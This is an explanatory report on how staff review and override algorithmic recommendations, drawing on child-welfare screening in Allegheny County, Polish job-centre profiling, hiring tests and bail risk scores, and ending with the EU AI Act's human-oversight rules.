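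Employers could also use planted errors to measure how well staff review recommendations. Suppose an agency adds 40 invented cases with wrong recommendations to a caseworker's queue over a year, and she corrects 12. Her estimated *d* is 30%, although with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. The agency would also need to add invented cases with correct recommendations and measure how often she overturns them, because otherwise a caseworker who suspected a test could score well by rejecting everything. The cases would have to be invented because a real person could lose a benefit if the caseworker missed an error planted in their file.

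## Child welfare in Pennsylvania and job centres in Poland: how often staff override

In 2016 and 2017, a programming fault put wrong risk scores in real children's files in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Researchers later compared what staff had done with right and wrong scores, a test no agency could have set up deliberately. Staff there overrode the software's strongest recommendation about a third of the time. For Polish job centres there is only a national count, which shows that staff changed the software's result in 0.58% of cases. Review may well have worked in Pennsylvania and failed in Poland, but the two override rates don't establish that.

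### A score for the hotline

When someone reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener in Allegheny County decides whether to send an investigator ("screen in" the case) or close it ("screen out"). Since August 2016 screeners have had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them. They don't use it to screen allegations of abuse or severe neglect, which the county must always investigate, according to *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

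According to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, the score from 1 to 20 predicts the risk that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The software scores every child in the household and displays the highest score. It draws on the family's earlier contacts with child welfare, the courts, the jail and other county services, but does not use race. The original version also predicted whether someone would call about the child again, and displayed the higher of the two scores.

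Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Removal from home is a poor stand-in for harm, since it depends partly on what caseworkers and judges do, and some harmed children stay at home. The score also covers the next two years, while the screener has to decide whether this call needs an investigation now. She can reasonably close a case with a high score if, for example, a colleague investigated the same complaint last week.

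Besides the score, she has the caller's account and the county's records on everyone involved, which contain hundreds of items. The software uses only information she could look up herself, though she may not have time to read it all.

During the period of the fault, a score of 18 or more for removal produced a "mandatory screen-in" label, though the screener could still close the case if a supervisor approved. In later versions, a high-risk notice replaces the number when the score is above 17 and the household includes a child of 16 or under. A low-risk notice recommends closing some cases that involve only older children, but a screener can investigate them without special approval. The county has thus made it harder to leave a high-scoring family alone than to investigate a low-scoring one. This makes sense if missing a child in danger is the worse mistake, but *Better Together?* (2025),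 a field experiment on a child-protection score, notes that investigations can also be intrusive and traumatic.

### What staff did with wrong scores

The fault made some database queries return zero when a family had a record. An earlier child welfare case could therefore be left out of the score calculation even though the screener could still open the record. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or close to it.

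In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova treated the fault as a natural experiment, in which one thing changes and the rest stays the same without a researcher arranging it. The score and the records normally agree, so when a screener investigates a high-scoring family, nobody can tell whether she relied on the score or the records. The fault changed the score but not the call or the records. Suppose two families both have a displayed score of 13, but the second family's score should have been 18. A screener who relied only on the score would treat them alike. If screeners investigate families like the second more often, they must be using other information.

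The researchers analysed 11,802 referrals (reports to the hotline) from August 2016 to December 2017, leaving out those where the screener had no choice. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. Investigators, who do not see the score, then opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low and 15% of the others, so they evidently agreed with the screeners that many of these families needed attention.

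When a family should have had the mandatory label, staff investigated at about the same rate whatever score appeared on the screen, including in some cases where the removal score was more than 12 points too low. The students in the flight simulator, by contrast, often missed events that their computer aid did not flag.

Screeners were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those the software had labelled by mistake, so they followed wrong labels less often than correct ones. The wrong labels didn't necessarily cause all the investigations of mislabelled cases, since screeners investigated about 45% of cases overall. Among cases below the highest scores, the researchers saw no comparably clear correction of overestimates.

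The screeners did take some account of the tool. They investigated 58% of the families who would have qualified for the label before the tool was introduced, and 71% of those who qualified afterwards.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original records and time to read them mattered most. The screeners had also learned the job without a score, so they knew how to interpret the records. The researchers asked whether people hired later would do as well. The data end 16 months after the tool's launch. Now, a decade after the launch, many of the screeners have presumably never worked without it.

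A more recent study, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026), analysed transcripts of workers discussing such scores with each other. It found that they disregarded mid-range scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match. They explained disagreements by saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and did not account for context. Both are real limitations of a score built from old records, but a caseworker could cite them to dismiss any score she disliked, so checking whether she had a good reason would require looking at the case.

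### Overrides and racial disparities

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and their colleagues asked what would have happened in Allegheny County if the score alone had decided whom to investigate. In their original analysis, it would have selected 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the decisions that staff made with the tool was 9 points. The county then told the researchers that it used different data and exclusions for its own analysis, and sent them a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reported the new results:

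| Who or what decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held when the data changed, and it doesn't seem to depend on the score cutoff the researchers chose. Under their hypothetical policy, the county would investigate everyone in the high-risk range, or 58% of all children. If the county had investigated only children with the mandatory label, it would have selected 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That gap of 11.7 percentage points is still wider than the one staff produced, even though this narrower policy would have reached far fewer families.

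The score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff in the original analysis but 2 points less accurate in the new one, so Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was better. They also object to judging staff by how well they predict the outcomes the tool was designed to predict, because staff were not trying to predict those outcomes.

Rittenhouse and colleagues call evaluating the score without human decisions "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the score to be used without people. They instead compare decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019. Referrals involving Black children were initially 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points overall and by 6 points, or about 65%, among the highest-risk referrals.

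Two of the three authors helped to build the tool, so independent confirmation would be useful, though they had strong data covering a long period. The overall gap also widened again in later years, while the reduction among high-risk referrals lasted. An earlier evaluation that the county commissioned from Stanford researchers was less favourable. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), the evaluation found no "large or consistent" racial differences in the tool's effects and a slight fall in the number of children whom staff correctly screened out.

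The two research teams' results are compatible. Staff who could depart from the score treated Black and white families more alike than the score alone would have, and the score may have led staff to treat them more alike than they had without it. The improvement that Rittenhouse and colleagues found was greatest where the county restricts overrides, so their study is hard to use as an argument for unlimited discretion, but Cheng's team gives the county a good reason not to remove the discretion staff have.

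To check whether narrowing the gap had left more children in danger, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted referrals that staff had closed but that ended with a child in foster care within six months. These fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of referrals involving white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children. The researchers had no comparison group for this measure, so something other than the tool may have contributed to the fall.

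The county has updated the tool several times since the fault. At the end of October 2026, its web page still described screeners and supervisors as using the score alongside their own experience.

### Three profiles in Poland

Poland introduced its software in 2014, when job centres had too little money to offer training or subsidised work to most unemployed people. Until then, the law had given priority to certain groups, such as the long-term unemployed, and counsellors chose among them. The labour ministry presented the software as an objective replacement for these choices. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software took the answers to eight questions, including age, sex and education, from existing records. A counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview and picked the closest answers from a fixed list.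 Each answer carried points (0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a publisher of digital rights reports), which determined the person's profile.

| Profile | Share of unemployed people | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I, nearest to finding work | 2% | A limited range, including grants to start a business |
| II | 65% | The widest range |
| III, furthest from work | 33% | Almost none in practice |

The shares come from a January 2018 article published by HIIG, a German internet research institute. People in profile III could join only two kinds of special programme, which job centres rarely ran, or outsourced services, which few areas had. They could not appeal, and some did not know their profile or that the interview had been about one.

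Counsellors could change the profile, so formally the software only supported their decisions. According to ministry data from 2015, they changed it in 0.58% of cases, and 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. Each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people, so assuming one profile per person, there were on average between one and two changes per counsellor.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute this partly to the requirement that counsellors type a justification each time they changed the software's result, which took time and could attract the ministry's attention. A green message on the screen reminded them that the system registered all changes.

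Counsellors also had little time. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question they had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took no more than four minutes. Many interviews took place in shared offices, where people may not have wanted to discuss an illness or a debt.

Some counsellors benefited from leaving people in profile III. Job centres earned bonuses for getting more of the people they helped into work, which gave them a reason to focus on promising candidates. One counsellor called profile III "a big plus" because she hardly had to look after the people in it. The ministry's manual also encouraged suspicion of the unemployed. It allowed counsellors to change a profile if someone's attitude didn't match their answers, and advised hiding the list of possible answers in case people tried to cheat. Counsellors who followed this advice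 would be looking for people who had obtained too much help, and might overlook people the software had wrongly denied help.

The 0.58% figure understates the counsellors' influence, because they also chose the answers. The list of obstacles to finding work had 22 options but left out homelessness and a criminal record. For a homeless man, one counsellor would tick "too much competition" if she thought employers were rejecting him for having no address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. Counsellors did not have to justify shaping a result through the answers, and the person affected could not see what they had ticked.

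The ministry refused to publish the scoring rules until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal later held, on procedural grounds, that the scheme violated data protection standards. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reported that the government decided to end the scheme by December 2019, after criticism from judges, campaigners and a human rights watchdog. Because the Tribunal ruled on procedure, it did not decide how much checking by a counsellor would count as adequate review.

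### Why the offices differed

*How Context Matters* is a fitting title for a study of the Polish counsellors. *How context matters* (2025) argues that researchers have concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to over-rely on software, and that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology also shape how well staff can oversee it. The contrast with Allegheny County supports this:

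| | Allegheny County | Polish job centres |
|---|---|---|
| Information besides the result | The call and detailed county records | A short interview and job-centre records |
| Time | Apparently enough to consult the records | Often four or five minutes for the whole interview |
| Experience and training | Staff had made the same decision without a score | Staff had chosen whom to help under older rules; the manual warned of cheating |
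| Requirement for an override | A supervisor's approval to close a high-risk case | A written justification for any change |
| Possible source of blame | Harm to a child after staff close a case | Questions from the ministry about a change |

Staff sometimes override a decision even when they have to justify doing so. Allegheny screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a case with the mandatory label, but still closed about a third of these cases. Asking a supervisor who knows the work may be easier than typing reasons for a distant ministry. The screener also shares responsibility with the supervisor if the decision turns out badly.

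Fear of blame probably affected staff in both places, though these studies did not measure it. An Allegheny screener who closes a high-scoring case has reason to worry about what happens to the child. In Poland, changing a profile left a record that the ministry could check, while the harm from leaving it unchanged fell on an unemployed person who could not appeal. Both arrangements make it safer for staff to accept a result even when it leads to an unnecessary investigation or no help finding work.

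### How to read an override rate

The two override rates also cover different sets of cases. Allegheny's rate of about 34% covers only cases with the mandatory label, while Poland's 0.58% covers every profile. The Allegheny tool makes no recommendation for most scores below the label, so a screener who investigates a family with a score of 12 is neither following nor overriding it.

Even a well-defined rate is ambiguous, because a low one can mean that the software is accurate or that nobody is checking it. Suppose that two offices each handle 10,000 cases and override the software 58 times, the same rate as in Poland:

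| | Office with accurate software | Office with idle reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Software's errors | 60 | 3,000 |
| Errors that staff correct | 55 | 40 |
| Correct results that staff overturn | 3 | 18 |
| Total overrides | 58 | 58 |
| Errors that remain | 8 | 2,978 |

A high override rate is also hard to interpret, since some managers and judges have made results worse by overriding. An agency therefore has to estimate *d* and *f* from the earlier formula (the shares of wrong and right results that staff overturn), and it can't do this from the overrides alone. For example, in the office with idle reviewers, 2,960 of the 2,978 remaining errors are in cases that staff left unchanged.

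The agency should therefore draw a random sample that includes these unchanged cases and have experienced staff decide them again without seeing the software's result or the original decision. If 30 of 300 unchanged cases were wrong, the error rate among all unchanged cases would probably be between about 7% and 14%. In Poland, the second reviewer would have needed to interview the person again, because the recorded answers may themselves have been wrong. The agency should also report errors that help people separately from errors that harm them, and give results for different groups.

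Later outcomes are also useful, but they can mislead. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, the Stanford evaluation of the Allegheny tool, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) counted a decision to close a case as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. A child can be in danger for longer than that without anyone calling. The Polish profiles had a worse problem, because people in profile III received almost no help. If they stayed unemployed, the software would seem right about them, even if a training course would have got them a job.

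## Job tests and bail scores: when overriding makes decisions worse

The best evidence against letting people override software comes from two studies by economists, one of hiring managers and one of bail judges. Both used records of later outcomes, such as how long a new employee stayed. Their data are from before 2021 and concern simple scores, not current AI systems, but the managers and judges had the same freedom to disagree that many laws now require.

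### Managers who hired against the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service work, which they compare to data entry, test marking and call-centre jobs. Turnover was a constant problem. The firms paid for weeks of training, but half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

The firms bought an online test of applicants' computer skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red, using the answers that had best predicted how earlier workers performed. Hiring managers saw the colour but could still choose whomever they liked.

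The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare sites that had it with sites that did not have it yet. New employees stayed just over 25% longer once a site had the test. Managers could still override the test, so this result shows that having it was useful but does not show whether overriding it was harmful.

To measure overrides, the researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better colour. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool of applicants. Suppose four green, three yellow and three red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a red. She has hired the red over two greens and three yellows, so she has made five exceptions. If she had hired all three reds, each would have been hired over seven people, making 21 exceptions.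 Her exception rate is therefore 5/21, or 24%, close to the study's average of 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher, or roughly ten percentage points, was associated with stays about 6% shorter. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at sites with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at sites one standard deviation above average.

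The firms' data recorded hires but not job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would appear to have ignored the test. Such refusals may explain the high exception rates. The result held, however, in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where all of them were less likely to have refused.

Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who were hired there in a later month. Greens stayed about 14% longer, and yellows about 12% longer, than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence of bad overrides is therefore much clearer where managers hired reds than where they hired yellows.

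These managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues, who published the study in 2018, caution that a manager's judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs or teamwork. No firm in the study took discretion away from its managers, so it is also unclear how they would have responded.

### Bail judges and a risk score

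A bail judge decides whether a defendant awaiting trial goes home or stays in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, analysed 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. Judges usually decide from a written report, before a video hearing that tends to last less than five minutes.

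The report includes a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest. The software recommends jail only for defendants who score 6, about 16% of the total. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

A judge might override the software because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, rather than because she disagrees about who is dangerous. The researchers therefore compared each judge with a rule that releases the same share of defendants as she does. If she releases 80%, the rule releases the 80% with the lowest scores. Any difference in misconduct then comes from which defendants she released rather than how many.

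About 90% of the judges did worse than this rule, and the other 10% did better. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the rule, an increase of about 15%. The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, but that figure is much less certain, with a margin of error from about 41% to 97%. Angelova and colleagues published the study in an academic journal in 2025 with the 90% finding unchanged.

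### The missing outcomes

Nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have missed court or committed a crime if a judge had released him. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes (the "labels") are known. It makes it difficult to compare the judge's decisions fairly with the score, because following the score would have meant releasing some people whom the judge jailed.

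Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and a rule using the score would also release 800, but not exactly the same ones:

| Who would release them | Defendants | Misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|
| Both the judge and the rule | 700 | 70 |
| Only the judge | 100 | 30 |
| Only the rule | 100 | Unknown |
| Neither | 100 | Unknown, but not needed |

The judge's misconduct rate is 100 out of 800, or 12.5%. A careless researcher might assume that the 100 people whom only the rule would release are like the 700 whom both would release, and so expect 10 of them to commit misconduct. The rule's rate would then be 80 out of 800, or 10%, and the judge would look worse than the rule.

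But perhaps she jailed those 100 people because the reports described threats to witnesses, and 50 of them would have committed misconduct. Then the rule's true rate is 120 out of 800, or 15%, and the judge is better. With no information about the 100, the rule's rate could be anywhere from 8.75% to 21.25%. When Angelova and colleagues tried this approach on the real data, they found that the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

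They solved the problem with the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. In the example, suppose that judges who release 90% of the people the rule would release see a misconduct rate of 11% among those released, and judges who release 95% see 13%. Extending that line to 100% gives an estimated rate of 15% if all 800 were released, so the judge, whose rate is 12.5%, did better than the rule.

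In the real city, the line hardly rose. Judges who jailed more people did not see less misconduct among the people they released, which suggests that they weren't jailing the riskiest defendants. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a similar pattern in earlier work, in which stricter judges jailed additional people from across the range of predicted risk.

The researchers estimate that 14.7% of defendants would commit misconduct if the city released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. The misconduct rate would be lower, as the researchers say, but the total number of incidents would rise from about 13.2 to 14.7 for every 100 defendants, because the judges released only 83% of them.

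The method depends on the line continuing as expected. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the score.

### What the better judges did differently

To find out what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into two groups. On average, the better group's misconduct rates were 1.5 percentage points below the score's, and the worse group's were 3.5 points above the score's. The better group is slightly larger than the 10% who beat the score because it also includes judges whose results were too uncertain to place them confidently in the worse group.

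The better judges overrode the score about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. Years of experience, politics and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was one of eight characteristics tested, so it may be a coincidence.

The groups differed in how they used information that the score left out. The worse judges were more likely to jail people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither was a particularly good sign of risk. They also set cash bail more often, without reliable information about what defendants could pay. The better judges more often released people on conditions such as drug treatment, supervision or staying away from a victim. In a survey of 28 of the judges, those in the better group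 placed more weight on mental health, addiction and money, and less on race.

The worse judges also overreacted to bad news. After a judge in this group handled the case of a defendant arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while out on bail, the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better group's rate barely changed. Across all the judges, the release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

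*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) partly explains when a second judgement helps. In its mathematical model, a manager and an algorithm each assess applicants with a given accuracy. They choose the best people when their assessments are independent, because a manager who repeats the algorithm's assessment adds nothing. But the manager's assessment also has to be accurate. The worse bail judges often disagreed with the score, and acting on those disagreements led to more misconduct.

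A judge's performance in the first half of the study was a fairly good guide to her performance in the second, so a court could have picked out the better judges by their past results, but not by their override rates or CVs.

### Are people with AI better than either alone?

Bail judges and recruiters might be unusually bad at working with software. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with an AI system to people alone, and to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

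| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| – in tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 |
| – in tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 |
| – where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| – where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI usually improved people's results, but when the AI was better than the people, their involvement usually made its results worse. Combining the two produced a gain in creative tasks, but the gain was not statistically significant on its own because few experiments covered such tasks. Combinations did worst at choosing between options, which is what most decisions covered by human review laws involve.

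In one set of experiments, an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. With the same set-up, the AI was also 73% accurate at classifying pictures of birds, but people were 81% accurate and the combination reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the software. This would explain why a reviewer's knowledge of the work matters more than permission to disagree.

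The better of the two is a demanding standard, because an employer often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its software is more accurate. The experiments also varied widely, so the average does not predict how a particular office would do.

The loss has not disappeared, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when it included only experiments from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to the 2024 analysis, finds that people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations across 171 comparisons. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 analysis, so this doesn't establish that the loss has grown. People with AI still did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations.

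### Algorithm aversion in the field

In experiments, people often follow wrong advice, but officials with years of experience sometimes pay little attention to good advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reviews several examples from American courts. In a randomised trial, giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. In Virginia, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores, but they relied on the scores less over time, and the expected improvement in public safety did not appear. Researchers who observed a police department and a criminal court found that staff resisted the tools. Where staff did accept them, discretion tended to move to parts of the process that outsiders could not easily see.

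Some of this resistance comes from judges having different aims from the software's designers, rather than from algorithm aversion. Virginia's judges were lenient towards young defendants even when their scores were high. Youth predicts reoffending, but many people also regard it as a reason for mercy, so a judge may accept the prediction and still give a shorter sentence.

Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone on the software's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime, whereas a judge who overrides it has to defend the decision alone.

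### Is misconduct or a short stay the right measure?

Defenders of discretion can reply that these studies measure too few outcomes. A worker who leaves after two months for a better job has done nothing wrong, and a manager may sensibly prefer a fast worker who stays four months to a slow one who stays six.

Hoffman and colleagues tested that possibility at six of the firms, which recorded how much work each employee completed per hour. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, and the data were precise enough to rule out all but a very small benefit. The managers could still have had unmeasured aims, such as giving a first chance to someone with a poor work history. An employer that shares that aim could write it into its hiring rules, so an applicant's chances don't depend on which manager reads the file.

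Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis counting only missed court dates, then only new arrests, then only arrests for violence. They also weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, and 91% of judges did worse than the score on that measure. The law requires these judges to consider only misconduct, so the measure seems a fair way to assess them.

The objection is stronger where officials may legitimately pursue several aims. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that choosing which outcome to predict and how to measure accuracy is a value judgement. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) adds that accuracy may not be a justice system's most important goal. A sentencing judge has to weigh punishment and mercy as well as risk, so frequent disagreement with a risk score is weak evidence that she sentences badly.

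### Do the scores carry past discrimination?

A risk score is based on arrest data, and arrests depend partly on where police patrol. If police are more likely to arrest a Black man than a white man for the same behaviour, the score will overstate the Black man's risk. The bail study also used new arrests to assess the judges, so a judge who rightly discounted a biased arrest record could look unskilled.

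Missed court dates depend much less than arrests do on where police patrol. Most judges did worse than the score on that measure too, so biased arrests are unlikely to explain the whole finding. The score could still be unfair in other ways, for instance because poorer people find it harder to get time off work or transport to court.

Discretion did not reliably correct for unfairness either. Among defendants who posed the same risk, only about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the score did. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so there was little sign in this city that the less accurate judges had given up accuracy for equal treatment. Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because judges did not follow the recommendations equally for both groups.

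There is less evidence on job tests. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) cites a 2008 study of a retail chain whose test led to new employees staying longer, without reducing the share who were from minorities. That is reassuring about one test, but another could easily exclude people its designers never considered. Checking a test's results for each group is a better remedy than letting managers make exceptions, since the managers may share the bias.

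### The rare case

Review is also meant to catch cases that the software gets badly wrong, such as that of a defendant whose file contains another man's convictions. An average can hide such cases. Suppose a judge overrides the software 200 times, making the result worse in 60 cases, better in 40 and no different in the rest. Her overrides do more harm than good overall, but if one of the 40 freed a man the court had mistaken for someone else, he would have stayed in jail had she not been allowed to override the software.

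Neither study can resolve this objection. Angelova and colleagues measured each judge's decisions as a whole, and even those estimates were usually too imprecise to rate an individual judge. Weighting misconduct by its cost accounts for the harm that released defendants do, but not the harm to people kept in jail by mistake.

But the objection does not justify complete freedom to override. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* suggests that people may need the power to override a recommendation when the data contain errors or the case has unusual facts. The screeners in Allegheny County used their discretion well in much this way, but they could check detailed records, while the bail judges had only a short report. A court could ask for a specific reason for each override, give judges time to check it, and later tell them how the people they released had behaved. Angelova and colleagues likewise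 recommend giving judges regular feedback and training them to use the information that helped the better judges.

Requiring a reason may not be enough to keep overrides balanced. In the same city, pretrial officers could recommend departing from the score only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, and in almost all of those they recommended jail.

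## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

The bail judges could override a score, but they had only a short report to help them decide when to do so. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires more than the power to override. Companies that supply certain AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them, and organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to competent people with the authority to carry it out. These duties take effect on 2 December 2027.

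### Which systems count as high-risk

The duties cover only "high-risk" systems, which the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines mainly by their purpose. The workplace uses listed in Annex III include recruiting and selecting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating workers. The public service uses include assessing whether people qualify for essential benefits, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits.

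A system with one of these uses is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence the decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, checks for departures from earlier decisions, and preparation for a human assessment. Software that files applications by vacancy would probably qualify, but a tool that ranks the applicants would not, even if its vendor describes the ranking as preparation for the hiring manager. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the exemption excludes systems that profile people.

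A vendor that relies on the exception must document its reasons before it sells the system and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see this assessment, but the vendor writes it and has an interest in the result.

Adding a human reviewer does not change whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's reading of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, likewise says that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a person makes the final one. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the AI Act therefore doesn't give employers an incentive to exaggerate what a reviewer does.

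Simple software may fall outside the Act, because the Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. People wrote the rules in Michigan's averaging formula and Poland's points table, so probably neither would count as AI. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* describes this as one of the main gaps in workers' protection.

### What the system must enable a reviewer to do

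Article 14 sets requirements for the system itself, so it mainly concerns the provider, usually the company that developed the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Their oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. People in experiments often followed wrong advice, so a provider should probably treat rubber-stamping as foreseeable.

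The provider must enable the reviewer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- **Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it goes wrong.** In the Austrian hiring experiment, the software underrated an applicant because it did not recognise an academic title. A reviewer who knew about that weakness would know which files to open.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** This is the weakest item, because a warning did little for the students in the flight simulator, yet a provider might claim to comply by putting one on the screen.
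- **Interpret the output correctly.** A fraud score of 80 could mean an 80% chance of fraud, or a higher risk than 80% of claimants. The difference is large. If two claimants in 100 commit fraud and both are in the top fifth, 18 of the 20 people in that fifth are still honest.
- **Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.** The reviewer must be able to do this "in any particular situation". Article 14 doesn't expressly forbid making it laborious, so a screen that takes one click to agree and a page of typing to disagree might still comply.
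- **Intervene in the system or stop it.** The Act mentions a "stop" button that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. That is easy to picture on a factory robot. For benefits software, a safe state presumably means that payments continue while staff decide cases without the score.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can waive this for police and border authorities. The Act does not require confirmation by two people for decisions made with hiring or benefits systems.

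### What the employer or agency must do

Article 14 lets the provider build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the customer (the "deployer") to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

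Article 26 covers several of the things a reviewer needs, but it doesn't mention time. The warehouse manager with forty alerts could have a training certificate and full authority to cancel a dismissal, but only ninety seconds for each case. A court might treat time as part of "necessary support". Article 26 also doesn't forbid employers from punishing reviewers who override the software, whereas the Platform Work Directive forbids platforms from doing so.

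Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Suspending a system may protect more people than reviewing individual decisions does. In Michigan, staff told the director that the software was finding fraud too often, and a rule like this would have obliged her to act on their warning.

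Many deployers assume that compliance is the vendor's job, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The vendor can explain how the software fails, but it does not control how many files a caseworker has to handle.

### Telling people and explaining decisions

Before an employer uses a high-risk system at work, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives. The Act does not require the employer to consult them or obtain their agreement, and Social Europe argues that learning of a system shortly before installation gives workers no real influence. The Act allows national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. In Germany, for example, works councils have stronger rights.

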